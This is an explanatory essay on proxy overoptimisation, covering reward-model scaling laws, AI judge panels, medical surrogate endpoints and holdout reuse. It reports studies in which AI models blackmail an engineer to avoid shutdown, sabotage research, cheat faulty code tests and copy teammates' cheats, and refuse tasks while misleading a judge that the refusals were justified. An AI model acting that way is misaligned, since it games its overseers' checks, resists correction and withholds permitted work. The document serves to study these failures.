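An employer can choose the manager as well as the pay scheme. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers companies that want both profits, which are easy to measure, and social impact, which is not. A large profit bonus would lead a neutral manager to neglect impact, but it would balance the priorities of a manager who cares too much about impact and would neglect profits on a fixed salary. In the paper's model, a company may therefore do best by choosing a manager who doesn't share its investors' priorities and giving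 that manager a large profit bonus.

This works only if the manager keeps caring about impact once a bonus is on offer. Some psychologists and economists argue that payment can weaken people's own motivation to do a job well, and a manager who lost interest in impact would have a strong incentive to ignore it. The Indian trial is somewhat reassuring, because after five years of individual bonuses, pupils still did better in subjects that didn't count towards the bonus. But the bonuses were small, and teachers who lost interest in science could still have raised science scores by teaching their pupils to read.

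## Evidence from machine learning: training against a measure

Researchers who train AI models can optimise the same model against the same measure for different lengths of time and record how well it meets the goal at each point. This shows when the measure and the goal diverge and when overoptimisation begins. An employer can't easily run a similar experiment to find out what would have happened if staff had chased a bonus twice as hard.

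### From human comparisons to a training target

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers usually start from comparisons. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They then train a reward model *r* to score answers, assuming that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ again turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

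The reward model then scores answers in place of people, and developers train the language model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty for moving far from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually comes once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word). A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged. Developers generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score.

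Wang and colleagues describe two common substitutes for human judgements, another AI model that grades the answers and an automatic check such as a test for computer code. Both are still proxies. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer to a maths problem gives full marks to a lucky guess.

### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring human preferences throughout training would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with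 the gold model.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The slope is zero, and the gain peaks, at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance under best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times that distance under reinforcement learning.

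The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, picking the top scorer from 22,000 answers is no better than picking it from six.

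Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons did better, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

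The regressional effect alone can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with normally distributed noise, as in the bank's fairness scores, a higher score still means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their formula also gives an estimate of the benefit of retraining. If developers covered the distance *d* in *k* equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward would be β*d* log *k* higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same from step to step, which the experiments did not test.

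Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How far more data lets developers optimise

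Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as a search for the best of many answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution. The best of *m* random answers is, on average, at most √(2 log *m*) standard deviations better than a typical one. A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* different answers and carries no information about any others, so nobody can use it to do better than the best of those. The KL budget *K*, meaning how far the model may move, sets another limit, because picking the best of *N* answers uses up roughly log *N* of it. The gain in standard deviations therefore cannot exceed

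√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, optimising a proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). The table sets *p* to 1.

| Comparisons | KL budget beyond which the limit stops rising | Limit on the gain |
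|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 |

With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget rises by at most 2.3, so someone using best-of-*n* can usefully choose from at most ten times as many answers.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the *n* at which best-of-*n* gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The first two are too close to tell apart. For the larger proxies, √log *M* predicted significantly better than log *M* when the labels contained no noise. The fits became slightly looser when the researchers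 added noise that changed a third of the labels. There is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but the exact formula is less certain.

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL budget grow in proportion to log *M*. If it grows more slowly, they give up some improvement, and if it grows faster, they risk overoptimisation. Doubling the dataset would justify adding about 0.7 to the budget. A developer can use this rule to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one. The researchers found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer training on human preferences wouldn't have. Their theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls after the peak, which depends on the proxy's particular errors. They tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and actual training of the language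 model to future work.

### Gold models have errors too

A gold model is only a stand-in for the goal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes prefer answers that merely appear to be what they wanted, and that their experiments can't detect this kind of overoptimisation.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained three language models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, the training score approached its maximum of 9 while the gold score fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

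When the smaller judges reasoned step by step before scoring, the gold score kept rising. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the models and found that it now refused the tasks and added text that misled the judge about whether the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this. The model that had refused the tasks also beat the comparison system about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where another OpenAI model is the judge.

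The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest judge that scored immediately reached 87.8 and the smaller reasoning judge behind the misleading outputs reached 85.9, yet training against them led to very different failures.

Tasks with known answers remove the need for a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a poor composite score that counted citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right.

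| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The score rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy collapsed because answers were missing from the outputs. The score rewarded more words than the output limit allowed, so outputs tended to run out of space before the answer line. The last row suggests that the model kept its legal ability, but it is based on only about 35 answers after training. The experiment provides little evidence about how often carefully built proxies fail, but it shows how badly a composite score can mislead when it leaves out an essential component, in this case whether the model gives an answer at all.

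### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for overoptimisation in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, it was highest when optimisation was complete. This shows that optimising a wrong proxy often causes no such decline, but the percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real proxies.

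"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" gives a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes the policy a point in a high-dimensional space. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the side, but it may fall as the policy moves along it.

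In a two-dimensional example, the proxy is *x*, and the possible points are those where *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and neither coordinate is negative. Optimisation starts at (1, 1), reaches the line *x* + *y* = 4 at (3, 1), and then moves along it to (4, 0).

| Point | Proxy *x* | True reward if it is *x* + 2*y* | True reward if it is 2*x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
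| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first true reward is at an angle of 63 degrees to the proxy and falls after the turn. The second is at 27 degrees and keeps rising.

This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain from moving directly in the proxy's direction. In the example, moving along the side raises *x* by 0.71 per unit of distance, down from 1 before the turn. If θ is 63 degrees, sin θ is 0.89, so optimisation stops at the turn. If θ is 27 degrees, sin θ is 0.45, so optimisation continues.

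The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of environment. Karwowski and colleagues designed it to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most would still be rising. It therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement. Developers might estimate θ from expert judgements of the goal, but if the true angle is larger than their estimate, the rule may give no protection.

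Developers who can score the goal during training don't need to know the angle. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops training when an outside evaluation indicates overoptimisation. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimising, and it interrupted only 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) levelled off caught only 38.3% of overoptimising runs, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy runs.

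### What a KL limit can do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made the model stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the judges that scored immediately, and it did not prevent overoptimisation.

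Other results are more favourable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty usually worked reasonably well. Penalising the size of the training gradient, which determines how strongly each step changes the model, worked better, especially when the reward model was weak. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty also worked well. The form of the limit seems to matter. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes constraining the overall distribution of outputs instead of penalising each token.

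Even a limit that works well does not make the proxy more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and recommends correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training succeeds without a KL penalty. A limit on KL divergence is weakest when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, because a model can then get a very high reward while barely changing from its starting point.

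A strong KL penalty can also prevent real improvement. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was making a model cheat less, but strengthening the penalty removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the model back towards its original mixture of honest and dishonest solutions, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would produce.

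### What several judges can do

Developers can also average several reward models or AI judges, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. If each judge's error has variance *v* and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *J* judges has an error variance of

*v*(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)/*J*.

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges is only as effective as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges can match more than two independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains against an averaged reward carry over to the gold reward if the two rewards are close enough on the original model's outputs. Averaging brings the two rewards closer only by cancelling errors that the judges don't share.

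Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four AI judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because they measured the panel's errors against another AI judge, whose random mistakes look the same as mistakes the whole panel shares.

They also used judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. A panel of five picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a single judge on average. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The panel did more to reduce how much the winning score overstated the answer's quality than to improve the choice of answer. On the 120 test problems, more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores had no detectable advantage over a plain average in picking correct answers.

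Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all make. If every judge gives long answers two extra points, the scores agree perfectly and are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better. Detecting the error requires information from outside the panel.

With continued training, a model can learn to exploit errors that evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems using rewards from a panel of AI evaluators instead of the correct answers. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

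### Training on an ethics test

A test of ethical conduct can become a training target too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

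Their main test averaged three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios built like those in the test, keeping only examples in which the assistant behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved no better in the new examples but explained its reasoning better, and training on them reduced misconduct much further.

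| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour and better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept out of training, so the test score had diverged from the goal it stood for. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models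 in situations very different from its training.

In the examples in the last row, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer. These conversations look very different from the test because the user, rather than the assistant, has to make the decision. Training on them matched the test result of a dataset 28 times larger and did better on the audit.

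Training examples that differed from the test helped little unless the advice in them was good. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers' explanation is that good advice teaches the reasons for acting well, while examples of good behaviour may teach only what to do in one kind of situation. The experiments fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the advice differed from the scenarios in several ways.

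Material even less like the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations made misconduct on the test fall faster, although the assistant never needed the tools.

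The experiments mostly used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the company that trains the models also designed the test and the audit. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used these methods on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work as models become more capable. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it. The audit covers more situations than the test but not every situation, so a model could do well on both and still misbehave elsewhere.

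### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also begin to exploit a measure without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one faulty automatic test rejected correct code. Agents could pass that test only by breaking a rule in the instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

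In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' parameters were the same in both situations, so testing agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

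In the teams' first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Many agents still cheated after seeing cheats that had been caught. When the record said that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. Permission can't explain why agents cheated after seeing rejected cheats, but those cheats still showed them how to pass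 the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came before the cheat had been accepted. When a warning named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning, and 2 when there were two.

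Vaid also found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

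Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Accepted cheats led to more cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may differ in other experiments. Most of Vaid's experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. The experiments show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in teams of agents that companies use.

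## What makes an outcome measure held out

In several of the experiments on teachers and language models, the researchers found divergence only because they had a second measure that nobody was optimising. In Kenya it was a set of exams that didn't affect the prizes, and in "Teaching Claude Why" it was an audit that wasn't used in training. But a second measure can mislead too. When one language model learned to refuse tasks and make the refusals look justified, the gold judge kept giving it high scores.

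A measure of the goal counts as held out if it meets four conditions:

- It tracks the goal, including among the candidates that optimisation produces.
- Its errors are independent of the proxy's errors.
- It plays no part in selection, reward or training.
- It is precise enough to show a change that matters.

### Tracking the goal

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the irregular beats, in the hope of preventing deaths. Medical researchers call a measurement like the frequency of irregular beats a *surrogate endpoint*, meaning a proxy for an outcome that patients care about, such as survival.

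The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the surrogate with deaths. Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after following patients for ten months on average.

| | Drug | Placebo |
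|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats of everyone who entered the main trial, yet patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. This is another example of the causal mechanism, because irregular beats were a sign of a damaged heart and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms.

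CAST is a hard case because a surrogate like this can meet the other three conditions. Suppose a second doctor had recorded the patients' heartbeats for a day on different equipment. This recording would also have confirmed that the drugs were working, even though its errors would have been largely independent of those in the first doctor's recording, nobody would have used it to choose a drug, and it would have measured the irregular beats precisely.

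In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, so among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment should do no better or worse than those who did not. The CAST drugs failed this test.

Blood pressure is a better surrogate, because trials of several kinds of drug have found that lowering it prevents strokes. But the trials cover only those kinds of drug, and a new one could lower blood pressure and still harm the heart through another effect. Similarly, an exam may predict later success less well once teachers coach pupils for it, so researchers need to test a surrogate under the kind of optimisation they plan to use.

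### Independent errors

The bank choosing a credit model can illustrate the second condition. As before, true fairness *G* and the score's error *X* are independent, each with variance 1, so models that score 4 have an expected fairness of 2. The bank now measures them again with a second measure, *O* = *G* + *Y*, whose error *Y* also has variance 1 and is independent of *G*. The average reading on the second measure is

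E[*O* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × (Var(*G*) + Cov(*X*, *Y*)) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*)).

If the two errors have correlation ρ, this comes to 2(1 + ρ) for models that score 4.

| Correlation between the errors | Average reading on the second measure | Share of the score's overstatement that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0% |

If the errors are independent, the second measure averages 2, the true value, although each single reading is as noisy as the original score. If their correlation is 0.5, it averages 3, so the bank would think its score had overstated fairness by 1 when it had overstated it by 2. Measuring more models would not help, because 3 is already the average.

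Two AI judges built on similar models are likely to have this problem. Afrin and Shihab's panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between any two judges' errors. If a developer selected outputs with one such judge and checked them with another, the second would give a score of about 3.1 in the bank's example. Afrin and Shihab's method may overstate the correlation, but even half of it would hide more than a quarter of the problem.

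*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes where some of the shared error comes from. Earlier research found that AI judges prefer long, fluent and confident answers, and favour their own text. An agent might politely tell a customer that it has made a booking when the booking failed. Two judges that respond to a confident tone will both pass it. The booking database can be wrong too, but the politeness of the message doesn't affect it.

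People make the same mistake without AI judges. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites the British Post Office's Horizon computer system. Horizon produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Auditors treated Horizon's output as the truth, so they repeated its errors.

Bajaj distinguishes failures that a known but missing check would catch from failures that no function of the available signals can reveal. A bug in a widely used reinforcement learning library is an example of the second kind. The library miscalculated a correction, but the training loss fell as usual and the evaluation scores seemed to improve. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. Other statistics from the same training run would probably have looked normal too, so finding the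 bug took evidence from outside the run.

A developer can estimate how much error two measures share by testing both on cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. This works best on outputs that the proxy scored highly after optimisation, because two measures that rarely make the same mistake on ordinary answers may still both overrate answers that use a trick learned in training.

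### How reuse spends independence

A held-out test stays independent only as long as nobody acts on its results. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions of a model and scores each one on about 625 held-out yes-or-no questions, which gives a standard error of 0.02 for a score near 0.5. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 0.05 too high on average. With 10 versions the excess is about 0.03, and with 1,000 it is about 0.065. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the real excess smaller.

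Picking the best score once is a fairly mild form of reuse, but using each result to decide what to try next is worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random variables each. They gave every record one of two labels at random, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. They used half the records for training and held out the rest.

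In one simulation, an analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training half of the data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out half, and combined the best 500 into one classifier. The classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half, but only 50% of the time on fresh data. Because the analyst had used the held-out half to choose the variables, it was no longer a valid check on the result.

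Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, it follows these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it gives the analyst only the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it gives the held-out answer with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
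4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold also varies slightly at random. An analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the held-out records except that they agree with those results, so the records stay useful. The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, as long as few of the questions draw on the budget.

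In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout's accuracy estimates were correct to within its threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so these results show that the method can work in practice, but the proof's full guarantee does not apply to them.

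Machine-learning contests face the same difficulty. On the contest site Kaggle, entrants submit predictions for cases whose answers they can't see, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did on some of those cases. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant with no skill could climb the leaderboard by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping those that get more than half the leaderboard cases right, and taking a majority vote among them for each case. The table gives approximate results for a leaderboard with 4,000 yes-or-no cases, the number used in the paper's simulation.

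| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 81% | 50% |

Their alternative, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, an entrant can see at most about 100 new scores, however many times they submit. For *k* submissions and *n* cases, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, while an attack on the ordinary leaderboard can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

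The danger may be smaller in practice than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's. There had been little overfitting in the original contest. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their last already behave as the Ladder would force them to.

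The Ladder is weaker if one person can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, though it also concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable.

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against overfitting to a particular sample, but they don't help when a measure fails the first condition. Even if CAST's organisers had kept a set of heart recordings perfectly held out, those recordings would still have made the drugs look beneficial.

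### Holding out data for a fairness constraint

Developers sometimes want to use held-out data during training, because a model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and break it on new people. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) splits the data in two and treats training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the model to reduce its errors and penalties on the first half. The other checks the fairness constraints on the second half and raises the penalty for any that the model breaks.

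This works because the second half influences only the penalties. A model may have thousands of adjustable numbers, but there is only one penalty per constraint, so the penalties can fit few of the chance patterns in the second half. Cotter and colleagues compared their method with one that uses all the data both to train the model and to enforce the constraints. The table shows results on separate test data. A violation above zero is the amount by which the model broke the constraint it violated most.

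| Task | Violation, data together | Violation, data split | Errors, data together | Errors, data split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high-crime areas | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Predicting high incomes | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS data) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Without splitting the data, the COMPAS model met its constraints in training but broke them by 0.038 on new people. Splitting the data nearly removed the violation but raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, partly because only half the data trained the model. Splitting made almost no difference for business records, where the model broke its constraints even on the second half of the data. Cotter and colleagues chose neural networks that were more complex than the tasks needed so that overfitting would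 be easy to see. A simpler model would probably gain less from splitting.

The second half of the data is no longer held out after training, because the model has adapted to it. Cotter and colleagues therefore needed a third dataset to test whether the method had worked.

### Enough precision to show a change

A measure can meet the first three conditions and still be too noisy to be useful. Suppose a team tests two versions of a model on separate sets of yes-or-no cases, and success rates are near 50%. The table shows how many cases each version needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

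| True difference between versions | Cases for each version |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 400 |
| 5 points | About 1,600 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |

The team usually needs fewer cases if it gives both versions the same ones, because cases that both versions pass or both fail then add no noise to the comparison. Blum and Hardt use such a paired comparison to set the Ladder's margin automatically.

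In CAST, the death rates differed by 4.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. With a tenth of the patients, the standard error would have been about 3.8, the same difference would have been weak evidence, and doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs.

Detecting rare failures requires especially large samples. If 1,000 tests reveal no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in every million uses. Before testing, a team should therefore decide how large a change would matter, or it may treat a failure to detect harm as evidence that there was none.

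### Why not use the outcome itself?

If people can measure the outcome, a proxy may seem pointless. Neth raises this objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to change the proxy over time so that it always counts the features that currently matter most and least. This would require measuring every feature and how much it contributes to the goal, and Neth points out that anyone who could do that would have little reason to use a proxy.

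Checking a proxy takes far less information than replacing it. Suppose the bank has 1,000 candidate models, with the same variances as before, and a proper study of a model's effects on borrowers is expensive. The bank would have to study all 1,000 to choose by outcome, but it could check the proxy by studying the 50 with the highest scores and 50 picked at random. The top 50 would average about 2.9 on the proxy but only about 1.5 on measured fairness, and the random group would average about 0 on fairness. The standard error of the difference in fairness between the groups would be less than 0.3. The bank would learn from these 100 studies that its score is useful but overstates fairness by a factor of two.

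Neth's own suggestion is to optimise the proxy while the true value seems to be rising, stop if it starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires even less information, because people need to know only the direction of change. Neth admits that the true value might fall from the start, in which case this strategy limits the loss but produces no gain. If the outcome measure is noisy, people may also stop too late, or stop when nothing is wrong.

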